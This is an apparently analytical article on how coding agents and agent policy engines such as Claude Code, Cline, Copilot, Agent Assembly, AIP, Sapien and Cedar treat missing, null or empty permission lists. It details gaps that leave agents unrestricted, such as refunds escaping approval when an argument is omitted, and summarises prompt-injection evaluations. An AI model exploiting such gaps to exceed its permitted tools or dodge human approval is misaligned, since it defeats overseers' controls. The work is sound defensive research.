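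People who visit a file-sharing site to look at photos are even less likely to look for mistakes. *Proximity Displays for Access Control* explains that end users treat permissions as a secondary task and rarely visit a website just to manage its security. Yet the settings are usually in a separate window they have to open. The thesis studies displays that put the permissions next to the photo or document, and finds that they help in some circumstances but not others.

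Students in the Grid experiment were no worse at removing access than at granting it when they were told exactly what to remove. Across all three groups, they succeeded in 63 of 108 attempts to deny access and 44 of 108 attempts to allow it. This is a rough comparison based on two pairs of mirror-image tasks, Charles and Kent, and Lance and Adria. It fits the idea that excess permissions are common in real organisations because nobody asks for them to be removed, rather than because removing access is harder than granting it, although four tasks are too few to establish this.

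None of this proves that most mistakes in real policies allow too much. The 2017 study started from refusals, so it could not count cases where an administrator restricted too much. Wool found many firewall rules that were too broad, but the checks looked for broad rules. The fairest test would be to take a random sample of permissions, ask the owners what they had intended, and record both kinds of mistake and how long each had existed. If the third explanation is right, the excess permissions should be older than the excess restrictions.

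### From conflicting rules to absent and empty fields

None of these experiments compared a missing field with an empty one. Participants worked with written rules, and the hard part was predicting which rule would take precedence. The results may therefore not fully apply to a policy that lacks the relevant line.

The most useful result is that the default had a large effect. In the Charles, Kent and Lance tasks, participants did best with the method whose default was already right. Many failed to correct a wrong default, even though they had a precise goal and knew that the policy might not do what it appeared to do. Someone who deletes the last entry of an agent's tool list while tidying a file has had no such warning. If the default allows every tool, as it does for a GitHub Copilot agent whose tool list has been deleted, everything the agent did before still works, so nobody complains.

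Developers may do better with agent policies, because a policy with three tools is far easier to check than a server with 500 files, and a developer who works with the product every day may know its defaults. They may also do worse. Reeder's participants could find both of the conflicting rules if they looked, but when a field is missing there is no rule to find, and a developer who uses several products has to remember a different default for each.

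The experiments also didn't test how people interpret an empty list (`[]`) or a missing one. People probably read an empty list of allowed tools as "no tools", but they might read a missing list as either "no tools" or "no restriction". If so, a system that allows every tool when the list is empty would mislead more people than one that does so when the list is missing.

A small experiment could settle this. Participants would see the same short policy with `allowed_tools` absent, null or empty, and say which of `read_file`, `send_email` and `run_shell` the agent may use. Half of them would also see a line listing the tools the policy actually allows. A second task would ask participants to remove the agent's last permitted tool, and the researchers would record whether they emptied the list, deleted the field or set it to null. The second task matters more, because a person can answer the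 first correctly and still delete the field out of habit.

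## Tool and server lists in Claude Code, Cline and GitHub Copilot

A developer who uses several coding agents may have to remember opposite defaults for fields with almost the same name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called `allowedMcpServers`, and Cline, a coding agent for the VS Code editor, has one called `allowedMCPServers`. Both let an administrator list the MCP servers that developers may connect to. As of December 2026, an empty list blocks almost every server in Claude Code but none in Cline.

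### The same empty list in two products

Claude Code follows the split reading. It allows all servers if the setting is absent but only servers that the organisation provides if it is `[]`, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. Cline follows the permissive reading and applies no restriction in either case.

Suppose a developer has set up two local servers, `files` and `database`, which run on the developer's own computer, and a remote one, `tracker`. The table shows how many of them the agent can connect to if nobody has changed any other setting.

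| State of the list | Claude Code | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 3 | 3 |
| `[]` | 0 | 3 |
| One entry, naming `files` | 1 | 2 |

Cline's list covers only local servers, so `tracker` connects in every row. Deleting the last entry raises the number of servers that connect from two to three, so Cline fails the monotonicity test in the same way Cisco's access lists do.

An empty list (`[]`) blocks all three of the developers' servers in Claude Code but allows all three in Cline, so an administrator who copied it from either tool to the other would get the opposite effect.

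In Cline, an administrator must set `mcpMarketplaceEnabled` to `false` to block local servers. Cline has kept that name for compatibility, although the VS Code extension no longer displays the marketplace it refers to. A second setting, `blockPersonalRemoteMCPServers`, blocks the remote servers that developers add themselves. If the administrator omits both settings, developers can use either kind of server.

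### How Claude Code decides whether a server may load

Claude Code reads settings from several scopes. The organisation deploys managed settings, each user has a personal file, and a project can have a shared file and a private one. Before loading a server, Claude Code runs three checks:

1. It merges the allowlists from all scopes into one, and does the same with the denylists (`deniedMcpServers`).
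2. If the server matches the denylist, Claude Code blocks it, and no other setting can override this.
3. If no scope has set an allowlist, the server loads. Otherwise, it loads only if it matches the merged allowlist.

Because of the merge, a user can broaden the administrator's allowlist. If the managed list is `[]` and the user's list contains `database`, the `database` server loads. A user can also add entries to the denylist but cannot remove the administrator's. To stop users from adding to the allowlist, the administrator has to set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to `true`, which makes Claude Code ignore the allowlists in the other scopes.

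If an administrator turns that setting on but leaves out the managed list, every server that passes the denylist loads, according to Anthropic, unless the application that launched Claude Code supplies a list. A developer's own allowlist no longer applies, so turning on the restriction can give that developer's agent more servers than before.

A managed allowlist can also stop working because another source of settings omits it. An organisation can deliver managed settings in several ways, such as from Anthropic's servers or in a file on each computer. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most settings in the others. If the file contains an allowlist and somebody later sets a default model through Anthropic's servers, Claude Code stops applying the allowlist, because the server settings rank higher and don't include one.

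Since version 2.1.273, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` prevents this. While it is on, Claude Code takes the allowlist from the highest-ranked source that has one. `/status` and `claude doctor` also identify an administrator's list that is not in force.

### Why one URL entry changes the rest of the list

An allowlist entry in Claude Code can identify a server by its name, its URL or, for a local server, the command that starts it. The user chooses the name and can call any server `github`, so Anthropic warns that a name entry is not a security control. Cline's allowlist matches local servers only by name, so it has the same weakness.

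Claude Code limits the problem by ignoring names once the list contains a stronger type of entry. If there is at least one URL entry, every remote server must match a listed URL. If there is at least one command entry, every local server must match a listed command exactly, including all arguments. Otherwise, a user could get an unlisted server past the check by giving it an approved name.

As a side effect, deleting an entry can let a server in. Suppose the list contains the name `tracker` and the URL of a code-hosting service. A remote server called `tracker` at some other address cannot load, because names don't count for remote servers while the list has a URL entry. If somebody deletes the URL entry, any remote server that a user calls `tracker` can load. Claude Code therefore fails the monotonicity test in this case, although it passes when someone deletes the last entry of a list.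 The rule is still worth having, because without it that server would have loaded both before and after the deletion.

A URL entry can also lack a port. It then matches only the usual port for that type of address, unless the hostname contains a wildcard, in which case it matches every port. This narrow default makes an allowlist stricter but a denylist looser. In one of Anthropic's examples, a denylist entry for a staging server doesn't block the same server on port 8443. PIX firewalls treated a missing port as all ports, so an administrator who expects the same behavior here would be wrong.

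### Servers that skip the allowlist

Some servers load even when the allowlist is empty. The main group is the organisation's own servers, which an administrator can provide through the `managedMcpServers` setting or a separate `managed-mcp.json` file. The allowlist also doesn't apply to built-in servers, including the one that connects Claude Code to the user's editor, or to the Slack tools that Claude Tag sessions use to read a thread and post replies. Servers that run inside the application that started the session are exempt from both the allowlist and the denylist.

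Exempting the organisation's own servers makes sense, because an administrator has already approved them by deploying them. The one exception is a server whose definition in `managed-mcp.json` takes its address or command from a variable on the user's computer. That server still has to match the allowlist, because the user's computer then determines what runs.

Until version 2.1.259, every server in `managed-mcp.json` had to match the allowlist if there was one. An administrator could deploy one file to everybody and use allowlists to keep some of its servers from loading. After an upgrade, most of those blocked servers load even if nobody has edited a file, and Claude Code gives no notice of the change. Anthropic tells administrators who relied on the old behaviour to add denylist entries before upgrading.

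If `managed-mcp.json` is missing, users can connect to any server that the other settings allow. If the file exists but defines no servers, users cannot add any, and the ones they had already set up stop loading. Servers from `managedMcpServers` still load, so an administrator who wants to turn off MCP also has to leave that setting out.

### Invalid entries and nulls

Claude Code fails closed if it cannot interpret the managed allowlist. According to Anthropic, if the whole value of `allowedMcpServers` is invalid, for example a string instead of a list, Claude Code treats it as an empty list until somebody fixes it. If only one entry is invalid, Claude Code removes that entry and applies the others. This usually makes the allowlist stricter, but if the invalid entry was the only URL entry, Claude Code would again match remote servers by name.

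A null removes the key, so changing `[]` to `null` allows every server that passes the denylist. Changing `[]` to `"none"` still blocks those servers. In Ripple's custody policies, replacing an empty list with null also turned a refusal into an approval.

If the whole denylist is invalid, Claude Code ignores it and shows a warning because, according to Anthropic, denying every server would block servers the policy never named. Claude Code handles its permission rules, which determine what the agent may do and when it must ask first, better. If it cannot read the list of denied actions, it also withholds the permissions in the same block, so that, in Anthropic's words, "the grants never apply without the restrictions written beside them." The same approach could work for servers, although an organisation that uses only a denylist would have no allowlist to withhold.

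Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code handles a managed settings file that is not valid JSON. Claude Code used to skip the file, but now it refuses to start, even if the only error is a missing comma. It still treats a missing file as normal, so if the file name is misspelled, Claude Code starts without the policy.

### Related settings in Claude Code

Several other settings treat absent and empty lists differently. The table combines Anthropic's *Settings reference* with Anthropic's documentation from June 2026.

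| Setting | What it limits | Absent | `[]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowedChannelPlugins` | Plugins that may push messages | Anthropic's default list | None |
| `availableModels` | Models a user can select | All | Only the default model |
| `allowedHttpHookUrls` | Addresses that automatic web requests may contact | All | None |
| `forceLoginOrgUUID` | Organisations whose accounts may log in | All | None |

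If `availableModels` is an empty list, one model is still available, because the list doesn't apply to the Default option. The setting `enforceAvailableModels` normally applies the list to Default too, but it has no effect when the list is empty. This exception is reasonable, since a coding agent can't do anything without a model, but it means an administrator can't turn the agent off with `availableModels` alone.

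If an administrator leaves out `allowedChannelPlugins`, users get a list of plugins that Anthropic has chosen. This avoids allowing every plugin or none, but the vendor has to maintain the list, and the permitted plugins can change without the administrator editing anything.

### The `tools` field of a custom agent

GitHub Copilot and Claude Code both let developers define specialised agents, such as one that only reviews code. Claude Code calls these agents subagents when the main agent delegates work to them. In both products, each definition is a text file with a short YAML header and a set of instructions. The header may contain a `tools` field, which lists the tools the agent can use.

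The table draws on GitHub's reference page and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

| `tools` field | Copilot | Claude Code subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | All tools | All tools available to subagents |
| `[]` | No tools | Probably refuses to launch |
| Only unrecognised names | No tools, and no error | Usually refuses to launch, with an error |

In Claude Code, "all tools" leaves out a few that only the main agent can use, and a subagent running in the background gets fewer built-in tools. The entry for `[]` is an inference from Anthropic's description of the refusal, which covers lists where no entry resolves to a tool and gives misspelled and unavailable names as examples. An empty list also leaves the subagent with no tools, so the same refusal probably applies, but anyone who wants a subagent without tools would need to test it.

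A null tool list also means "all" in the Copilot SDK, a library for building Copilot into other programs. GitHub recommends explicit lists so that each agent gets only the tools it needs. The same configuration has an optional field for skills, which are packages of instructions, but an agent without that field gets no skills.

Misspelling the name of a field is more dangerous than misspelling a tool. Claude Code ignores unrecognised fields in a subagent's header without reporting an error. If a developer writes `disallowed_tools: Bash` instead of `disallowedTools: Bash`, the subagent can still run shell commands. If they write `tool: Read` instead of `tools: Read`, it inherits every available tool. Since version 2.1.296, the debug log has named unrecognised fields and suggested corrections, but developers see these only if they start Claude Code with `--debug`. Kubernetes' command-line tool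 handles this better, since it rejects files with unrecognised fields by default.

### Ember, an agent with no tools and then all of them

GitHub hosts a public collection of Copilot agents called awesome-copilot. One of them is Ember, which its description calls "an AI partner, not an assistant." When GitHub's *Add Ember agent and Vega story skill* introduced the agent, its header contained this line:

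```yaml
tools: ["codebase", "terminalCommand", "fetch_webpage"]
```

Copilot recognised none of the three names and ignored them without an error. Because the list was still present, Copilot did not apply its default of allowing all tools. Ferries (2026) explained in *fix* that this "effectively gave Ember zero tools". The commit, da221ff of 9 April 2026, fixed the agent by deleting the line, which gave Ember access to every available tool.

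Ferries deleted the field deliberately. According to the commit message, this enables all tools, which is the correct behaviour for a general-purpose agent. The original list seems to have already included the terminal, one of the most powerful tools. But the new header permits more than the three names did, including any tools from MCP servers configured in the user's repository. Writing `tools: ["*"]` would have had the same effect and made the choice visible in the file.

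A narrower repair was possible. Context Architect, another agent in the collection, had two of the same invalid names, and a contributor replaced them with valid ones and kept the list, according to GitHub's *context-architect.agent.md*. Either repair ends the problem a user would notice, as in the access-denied cases Xu and colleagues studied.

GitHub has a good reason for ignoring unrecognised names. Developers can use the same agent file on GitHub's website, in a terminal and in several editors, and these products don't all have the same tools. An error for every unrecognised name would make these files hard to share. This reason doesn't apply when every name is unrecognised, because an agent that needs tools is then useless. Claude Code reports an error in that case. This keeps most of the convenience of sharing files, and it would have exposed Ember's problem on the first run.

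A correct name in a list can also become invalid later. GitLab's bug report *MCP server* describes one such case, in which GitLab renamed the tool `gitlab_search` to `search`. GitLab kept the old name as an alias, but saved agents that used it lost the tool without warning. A developer who notices such a loss may be tempted to delete the whole list, as Ferries did.

### The case for allowing everything by default

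People who install a coding agent want it to work immediately, but a strict default would make them list the allowed tools or servers first. By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server, and GitHub's sample testing agent omits the `tools` field to enable every tool. On a personal computer, a server allowlist would add little protection, because the person who adds a server would also write the entry that permits it.

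This argument is stronger for servers than for tools. Users normally choose each server, but an agent without a `tools` field also gets tools that nobody chose for it, including those from servers connected later. More tools don't always make an agent more useful. GitHub found that too many tools could slow Copilot down, and reduced its core set in VS Code to 13. A short default list might therefore suit new users at least as well as an unlimited one.

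Much of the remaining argument doesn't apply to separate managed settings. A new user on a personal computer has none, so a strict default that applied only when they were present would not affect that user. Anthropic has used this approach for channels, the feature that lets plugins push messages. In June 2026, accounts that logged in with an API key from Anthropic's developer console could use channels by default, but if their organisation deployed managed settings, an administrator had to turn channels on.

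Doing the same for `allowedMcpServers` would be harder. Some organisations deploy managed settings only to turn off telemetry, and their developers' servers would stop loading. Claude Code removes blocked servers from its list without a warning, so the developers might not know why, and a mistakenly strict policy would take longer to correct.

`allowManagedMcpServersOnly` would be a better place to start. An administrator who turns it on almost certainly wants to restrict servers, but without a managed allowlist the setting mainly cancels the restrictions users have set for themselves. Claude Code could treat the missing list as empty, or refuse to start until the administrator adds one. Either change would leave new users unaffected and inconvenience very few administrators who had omitted the list on purpose.

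## Agent policy engines: what their files permit by default

Claude Code, Cline and Copilot apply their lists only to their own agents. A policy engine is separate software that checks tool calls from many agents against a file of rules, so one default in its policy language can affect all of those agents.

Agent Assembly is an early-stage, open-source platform for managing groups of agents. Its command-line tool, *aa-cli 0.0.1-rc.2*, is a pre-release version. The documentation and source code for its policy language cover most of the ways a field can be missing.

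### Hosts, tools and unknown keys in Agent Assembly

An Agent Assembly policy is a YAML file with optional sections for settings such as network access, tools and spending. According to Agent Assembly's *Policy YAML Reference*, a policy without a `budget` section sets no spending cap, and one without a `schedule` section lets the agent run at any hour.

In an Agent Assembly policy, the `network` section contains an `allowlist` of hosts that the agent may connect to. If the section is missing or the list is empty, the agent can connect to any host, so deleting the last host from the list removes the restriction. Agent Assembly documents this clearly and repeats it in a comment in its "strict" sample policy.

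In Agent Assembly's *aa-gateway 0.0.1-beta.1*, the source code of the gateway that applies the policy, a single call to `unwrap_or_default()` turns a missing or null list into an empty one. Someone who writes `[]` to mean "no hosts" therefore gets unrestricted access. Writing `[""]` causes an error, because the validator rejects a list that contains a blank entry. To block all outbound connections, a policy author can instead deny `network_outbound` in the `capabilities` section, which covers broad categories of action.

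In Calute, a Python library with its own tool policies, an empty allowlist also restricts nothing, because the line `if self.allow:` skips the allowlist check. An agent's own policy completely replaces the global one, so giving an agent an empty policy removes any global restrictions on its tools.

The `tools` section of an Agent Assembly policy has an entry for each tool. The table shows what different entries mean for `run_shell`, assuming no other section or policy restricts it.

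| `tools` section | Can the agent use `run_shell`? |
|---|---|
| No entry for it, and no `"*"` entry | Yes |
| `run_shell: {limit_per_hour: 5}` | Yes, five times an hour |
| `run_shell: {alow: false}` | Yes |
| `run_shell: {allow: false}` | No |
| No entry for it, but `"*": {allow: false}` | No |
| No entry for it, but `"*": {limit_per_hour: 5}` | Yes |

An entry permits its tool unless it contains `allow: false`. The `"*"` entry covers every tool that has no entry, and also permits by default. An allowlist therefore requires `"*": {allow: false}` and an entry for each permitted tool.

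Agent Assembly's "balanced" sample policy omits that line. Its description includes the instruction to "allowlist the common tools", and the policy has entries for five of them, but it doesn't deny unlisted tools such as `send_email`.

Agent Assembly's validator rejects many invalid values, including an unknown capability, but it only warns about an unknown key, which the gateway then ignores. The command still exits with a success code, so an automated check that looks only at the exit code accepts the file. In one of Agent Assembly's test cases, the `network` section sets the unknown key `blocklist` to `"*"`, which looks like a ban on all hosts but has no effect.

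Some mistakes produce no warning in Agent Assembly 0.0.1-beta.1. The code collects unknown keys in the `budget` and `data` sections but never reports them. It can also silently discard the `tools` section. The recommended file format puts all the rules under a key called `spec`, and if somebody forgets to indent `tools`, it ends up beside `spec`, where the code that reads the outer layer drops it.

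A missing `scope` is safer. The policy then applies to all agents, and because the most restrictive policy takes precedence when several apply, the omission should only add restrictions.

### An approval rule that a missing argument switches off

A tool entry can also contain `requires_approval_if`, a condition under which a person must approve a call before it runs. The condition has one or more clauses joined by `AND` or `OR`. Each clause compares a variable with a value, as in `args.amount > 100`, where `args.amount` is the call's `amount` argument.

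Agent Assembly's gateway rejects a policy file at load time if a condition is empty or uses an unknown variable. If the gateway cannot evaluate a condition when a call arrives, it treats the condition as true and asks for approval. But a missing argument counts as no match, not as true, according to a comment in the source code.

Suppose the tool `issue_refund` has the condition `args.amount > 100`.

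| Situation | Condition | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is 250 | True | Yes |
| The amount is 40 | False | No |
| The call has no amount | False | No |
| The tool's argument is really called `total` | False | No |
| The arguments are not valid JSON | False | No |
| The gateway cannot parse the condition | True | Yes |

In the fourth row, the mistake is in the policy, so no refund ever needs approval. The check that runs when the policy loads accepts any name after `args.`, so it doesn't catch the mistake.

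True is the cautious result in an approval condition, as it is in an AWS deny statement. AWS's `StringNotEquals` returns true when the value is missing, but Agent Assembly's `!=` and `not_in` return false. A condition that requires approval for any recipient not on a list therefore allows a call without a recipient. Agent Assembly also has no operator that tests whether an argument is present, so a policy author cannot add a clause for a missing amount. The simplest safe condition is `tool == "issue_refund"`, which requires a person to approve every refund.

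The gap is harmless if the refund tool rejects calls without an amount. If the tool refunds the whole order by default, leaving out the amount could produce the largest refund and avoid approval. Crampton and Morisset were concerned about this kind of case.

Agent Assembly probably treats a condition on a missing argument as false because its gateway also handles actions that aren't tool calls and so have no arguments. If the condition counted as true, all of those actions would require approval too. A better rule might require approval if a tool call lacks the argument but exempt actions that aren't tool calls.

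### A policy that looks strict

The following policy seems to block all network access, limit spending, control refunds and ban the shell:

```yaml
network:
  allowlist: []
budget:
  daily_limit: 5.0
tools:
  read_file:
    limit_per_hour: 60
  issue_refund:
    requires_approval_if: "args.amount > 100"
  run_shell:
    allowed: false
```

In version 0.0.1-beta.1, the validator accepts this file with one warning, about the key `allowed`. Unless another policy intervenes, the agent can still:

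- connect to any host, because the list is empty;
- spend without limit, because the correct key is `daily_limit_usd`;
- issue a refund without approval if the call doesn't state an amount;
- run shell commands, because the correct key is `allow`;
- send email and use any other tool that the policy doesn't mention.

The only restriction that works fully is the limit of 60 file reads an hour. Agent Assembly's built-in scanner for passwords and keys also runs, regardless of what the policy contains.

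Here is a version that does what the author wanted, at the cost of sending all refunds for approval:

```yaml
network:
  allowlist: [api.example.com]
budget:
  daily_limit_usd: 5.0
tools:
  "*":
    allow: false
  read_file:
    limit_per_hour: 60
  issue_refund:
    requires_approval_if: "tool == \"issue_refund\""
```

It permits one host because an empty list would not block every host. The shell needs no entry because `"*"` covers it. Agent Assembly also recommends a dry run against recorded traffic after validation. The dry run could expose the faults in the first policy, but only if the traffic includes something the policy was supposed to stop.

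### Seven engines and their defaults

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) is a draft specification that implementations in five programming languages must follow. The other engines compared here are small projects. Four have public references for policy authors: KalGuard's *Policy Engine*, ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine*, Agent Policy's *Policy Language Reference* and the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) documentation. The remaining two are Agent Assembly and aiAuthZ, the gateway that Kodathala built and tested. The table records design choices and does not show how many agents run under each default.

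| Engine | If no rule matches | Effect of an empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Assembly | Allow, unless a `"*"` entry denies | All hosts |
| Microsoft Agent OS | Allow | All tools |
| ai-tool-guard | Allow | Not documented |
| KalGuard | The author chooses, and the documentation recommends deny | Not documented |
| Agent Policy | Ask a person | Not documented |
| AIP | Deny | Error, for the list of tools |
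| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | Deny, as shipped | No URLs |

The three undocumented cases involve lists inside a rule's conditions. In KalGuard and Agent Policy, a rule applies if every field in its condition matches, and a field matches if at least one value in its list does. Under a literal reading, an empty list has no value to match, so the rule never applies. But both engines treat a missing field as matching anything, and a programmer could easily treat an empty list the same way. An allow rule with an empty list of tools would then permit every tool. Developers could settle the question for KalGuard by evaluating a sample request with its library, which takes a few lines of code.

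If a policy file omits the `defaults` section, Agent Policy sends any call that matches no rule to a person for approval through chat. This avoids the choice between breaking an agent and giving it too much access. It works less well for an agent that runs overnight, and people who get many requests may start approving them without reading them. Agent Policy also accepts any string as a rule's effect, so a rule could return `dney` instead of `deny`, and the result would depend on how the enforcement point handles unrecognised effects.

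ai-tool-guard warns its users about its permissive default and suggests adding a catch-all deny rule. By its own description of how rules combine, that rule would block everything. The engine collects all the rules that match a call and applies the strictest, so an allow rule can't override the catch-all, whatever its priority. To get an allowlist, a developer would have to give the deny rule a condition that exempts the approved tools.

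ai-tool-guard treats a tool without a risk level as low risk. One of the project's examples requires approval for medium-risk tools, but a dangerous tool that nobody has classified would run without approval. Another example restricts billing tools to administrators by denying access unless the caller's roles include `admin`, so a caller with no recorded roles can't use them.

### Microsoft's specification and the subfolder that changes the default

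In Microsoft's specification, the default effect is allow, even if the engine has loaded no policy. The specification also defines an object that adapters for agent frameworks apply to each tool call. In this object, setting `max_tool_calls` to 0 disables tool calls, but an empty `allowed_tools` list permits every tool.

Microsoft defines when one such object is "stricter" than another, but the comparison leaves out `allowed_tools`. An administrator could delete a list that permitted only `read_file` and lower the maximum number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from 4,096 to 4,095. The new policy would permit every tool but still count as stricter than the old one. A system that used this comparison to approve stricter policies automatically would accept the change.

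An administrator can change the default effect to deny, but a policy file in a subfolder may undo this. The engine looks for policy files from the folder where an action takes place up to a root folder, then merges their rules. It takes the default effect from the most specific file. Suppose the root file denies by default and permits only `read_file`. A developer then adds a file to the `reports` folder that has one rule, which blocks deletions, and no `defaults` field. The engine treats the missing default as allow, which overrides the root file's deny, so an agent working in `reports` could now run shell commands.

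The specification does not let a subfolder override explicit deny rules, so an administrator can write the default as a deny rule in the root file, with the lowest priority and a condition that matches every tool name. A subfolder could still add allow rules, but leaving out a field would no longer allow every tool.

A default of allow also causes problems when a request is missing an attribute. A condition on a missing attribute is false for every operator, including `ne` (not equal). A rule that denies access when `agent_id` is not `admin` therefore does nothing if the request has no `agent_id`, and the default permits the action. Unknown fields in a policy are dropped without a warning so that older software can read newer files. By contrast, Kubernetes' command-line tool normally rejects unknown fields.

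The draft is inconsistent about how the policy engine should handle errors from outside engines, which it can consult for policies written in the languages Cedar and Rego. One part requires the policy engine to deny an action if communication with an outside engine fails. Another has it skip outside engines that return errors and, if all of them do, apply the default effect, which may be allow. Implementers could reasonably follow either part, and Microsoft would need to resolve the conflict before the five implementations can be expected to agree.

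### A schema that rejects an empty list

AIP resolves the ambiguity of `[]` differently, by rejecting an empty `allowed_tools` list. Its schema, a machine-readable description of a valid policy, requires at least one entry. If somebody deletes the last tool and leaves an empty list, validation fails with the error "empty allowed_tools". The policy's author finds out immediately and doesn't have to know how an empty list would be interpreted.

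The minimum-length rule works well in AIP because a missing list permits nothing, so an author who wants an agent without tools can delete the field. In an engine where a missing list permits everything, the same rule could lead an author to permit everything, since deleting the field is the easiest way to clear the error. A minimum length is therefore safe only if a missing list permits nothing or the field is required. AIP's suggested fix for the error is to add tools or tool rules, which could also lead someone to grant a permission they had meant to remove.

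In AIP, the `tool_rules` section holds more detailed rules, such as rate limits. A rule there allows the tool it covers unless the author chooses another action. For example, AIP blocks `run_shell` if it is not in `allowed_tools`. But if an administrator adds a rule limiting `run_shell` to five calls an hour and doesn't set an action, the documented default is to allow the agent to use it.

AIP is stricter about arguments than Agent Assembly is. If a rule requires an argument to match a pattern, AIP treats a missing argument as a violation, so a limit on refund amounts would block a refund with no amount. AIP converts a null to an empty string before matching, so a pattern that accepts empty text also accepts a null. Arguments that the rule doesn't mention are unrestricted unless the author turns on `strict_args`.

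aiAuthZ accepts empty lists and reads them strictly. The default policy contains an empty list of permitted URLs, which stops users' agents from fetching any web page, even if they may use the web tool. Kodathala also measured what a strict list can cost. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, the gateway permitted payments only to known payees. It blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested. The sample was small, but any list of known payees will have this problem the first time somebody pays a new one.

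### When a language model writes the policy

Much of the case for permissive defaults is that people don't want to write long lists before an agent can do anything. That argument is weaker if a language model writes the list. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an engine that generates a new policy for each task.

The generating model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation. It doesn't receive emails, web pages or other material the agent will read, because an attacker could hide instructions there. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common faults and produces a final version. A separate program, the enforcer, then compares each tool call with the policy.

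A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of calls. If a user asks the agent to read a file and email it to Alice, a simplified policy might look like this, with the dot meaning "followed by":

```
read_file . send_email(to="alice@example.com")
```

The enforcer denies any call that doesn't fit the sequence. The agent can't send the email before reading the file, send a second email, or use `run_shell`, which the policy doesn't mention. But the enforcer doesn't restrict arguments that the policy doesn't mention, so here the agent may read any file and write anything in the email. By default, Sapien therefore denies tools but permits arguments, much as AIP does without `strict_args`.

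A model can also get names wrong, much as people misspell keys. In one case, the generated policy got a parameter's name wrong, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues note that checking policies against the tools' schemas would catch this. The same check would catch the `total` mistake in Agent Assembly's approval rule.

The researchers measured the cost of the denials in runs without an attack:

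| | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 short ones | 108 longer ones |
| Models | 4 | 1 |
| Calls that Sapien blocked | 54 | 233 |
| Blocked calls per task run | 0.14 | 2.16 |

Some of these calls may have been the agent's own mistakes, so the counts are not exactly the number of legitimate calls blocked, but many were legitimate. One policy expected the name "London Luxury Hotel" because the user had written it that way, while the database contained "London Luxury". Other policies left out a tool that the agent needed to read information.

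On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of the blocked actions within one retry, helped by a message identifying the failed check. On AgentDojo, the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of the 54 denials, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. The blocked call was often the payment or email the task required, so the agent had no other way to finish. Even so, Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than an agent without a policy, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, its success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

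Tiffany and colleagues also tested a simpler system, in which a model generates only a list of permitted tools. It blocked only one call on AgentDojo across all four models, but that count misses some failures because the agent could see the list and often didn't try a tool that was missing from it. In one task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The generated tool list left out `send_email` because the user hadn't mentioned sending email, and the task failed when the to-do email called for a reply. Sapien handled the task by generating the rest of the policy after the agent had read the to-do list. That part of the policy permitted a reply only to the sender.

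On the full Toolathlon suite, the tool lists ruled out 32.4% of 212 attacks, and Sapien's more detailed policies ruled out 64.6%. The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, then looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Most of the attacks used tools that the task needed, so denying unlisted tools could not stop them. Tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien, including 148 seconds spent writing the policy, compared with 548 seconds without a policy.

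## Cedar, Rego and similar languages: rules that test a missing attribute

In Agent Assembly, a rule that required approval for refunds above $100 had no effect on a call without an amount. General-purpose policy languages, which developers also use for websites and company databases, can fail in the same way. Their rules can test any attribute the application supplies, so each language has to handle missing attributes. In Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, a rule that reads a missing attribute causes an error, and Cedar then ignores the rule. This is harmless if the rule grants access but can be dangerous if it refuses access.

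### How Cedar reaches a decision

Each Cedar policy is a single rule. It has an effect, either `permit` or `forbid`, and a scope, which can name a principal (the user or program making the request), an action and a resource. It may also have conditions that test other attributes. According to Cedar's documentation, each policy evaluates to true, false or an error, and the decision then follows three steps:

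1. If any forbid policy is true, Cedar denies the request.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy is true, Cedar allows it.
3. Otherwise, Cedar denies it.

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy is true for it and no forbid policy is. If a policy causes an error, Cedar decides as if that policy did not exist.

Cedar has no null value to return for a missing attribute. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues write in *Cedar* (2024) that they considered adding one but did not want to repeat a "billion dollar mistake", computer scientist Tony Hoare's name for his invention of the null reference.

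### A refund call without an amount

Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds of up to $500. A developer writes one policy that permits refunds and another that forbids large ones:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource);

forbid(principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

Here `context.input` holds the arguments of the tool call.

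| Amount | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | True | False | Allow |
| 700 | True | True | Deny |
| Missing | True | Error | Allow |

As with Agent Assembly, the danger depends on what the refund tool does with a call that has no amount.

Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy is true, and also if no permit policy is true. Neither theorem rules out allowing the third call, because the permit policy was true and the forbid policy was not.

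Skipping a permit policy that errors can turn an allow into a deny, but never the reverse. Skipping a forbid policy that errors can turn a deny into an allow. The simplest repair is to delete the forbid policy and put the limit in the permit policy, with the condition `context.input.amount <= 500`. A call without an amount then causes an error in the only policy that could permit it, so Cedar denies the call. This works only while no other policy permits refunds. Many companies will want to keep a forbid policy because it still applies if a colleague later adds a broader permit policy.

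One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in Cedar policies, describes the same failure in a network. A permit policy allows connections to every endpoint, and a forbid policy blocks the administrators' endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. When a connection comes from another network, the application leaves out `viaAdminNetwork` instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy therefore fails for the connections it was meant to block, and Cedar allows them.

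Skipping a permit policy never grants access, but it can block access that should be allowed. In another of the post's examples, a policy allows logins from the company's primary site, and from anywhere for a "break glass" account meant for emergencies. The policy misspells the attribute that identifies this account. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half of an "or" when the first half is true, so logins from the primary site work without an error. When someone tries to use the emergency account from anywhere else, the policy causes an error, Cedar skips it, and the login is denied.

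### Why Cedar ignores errors
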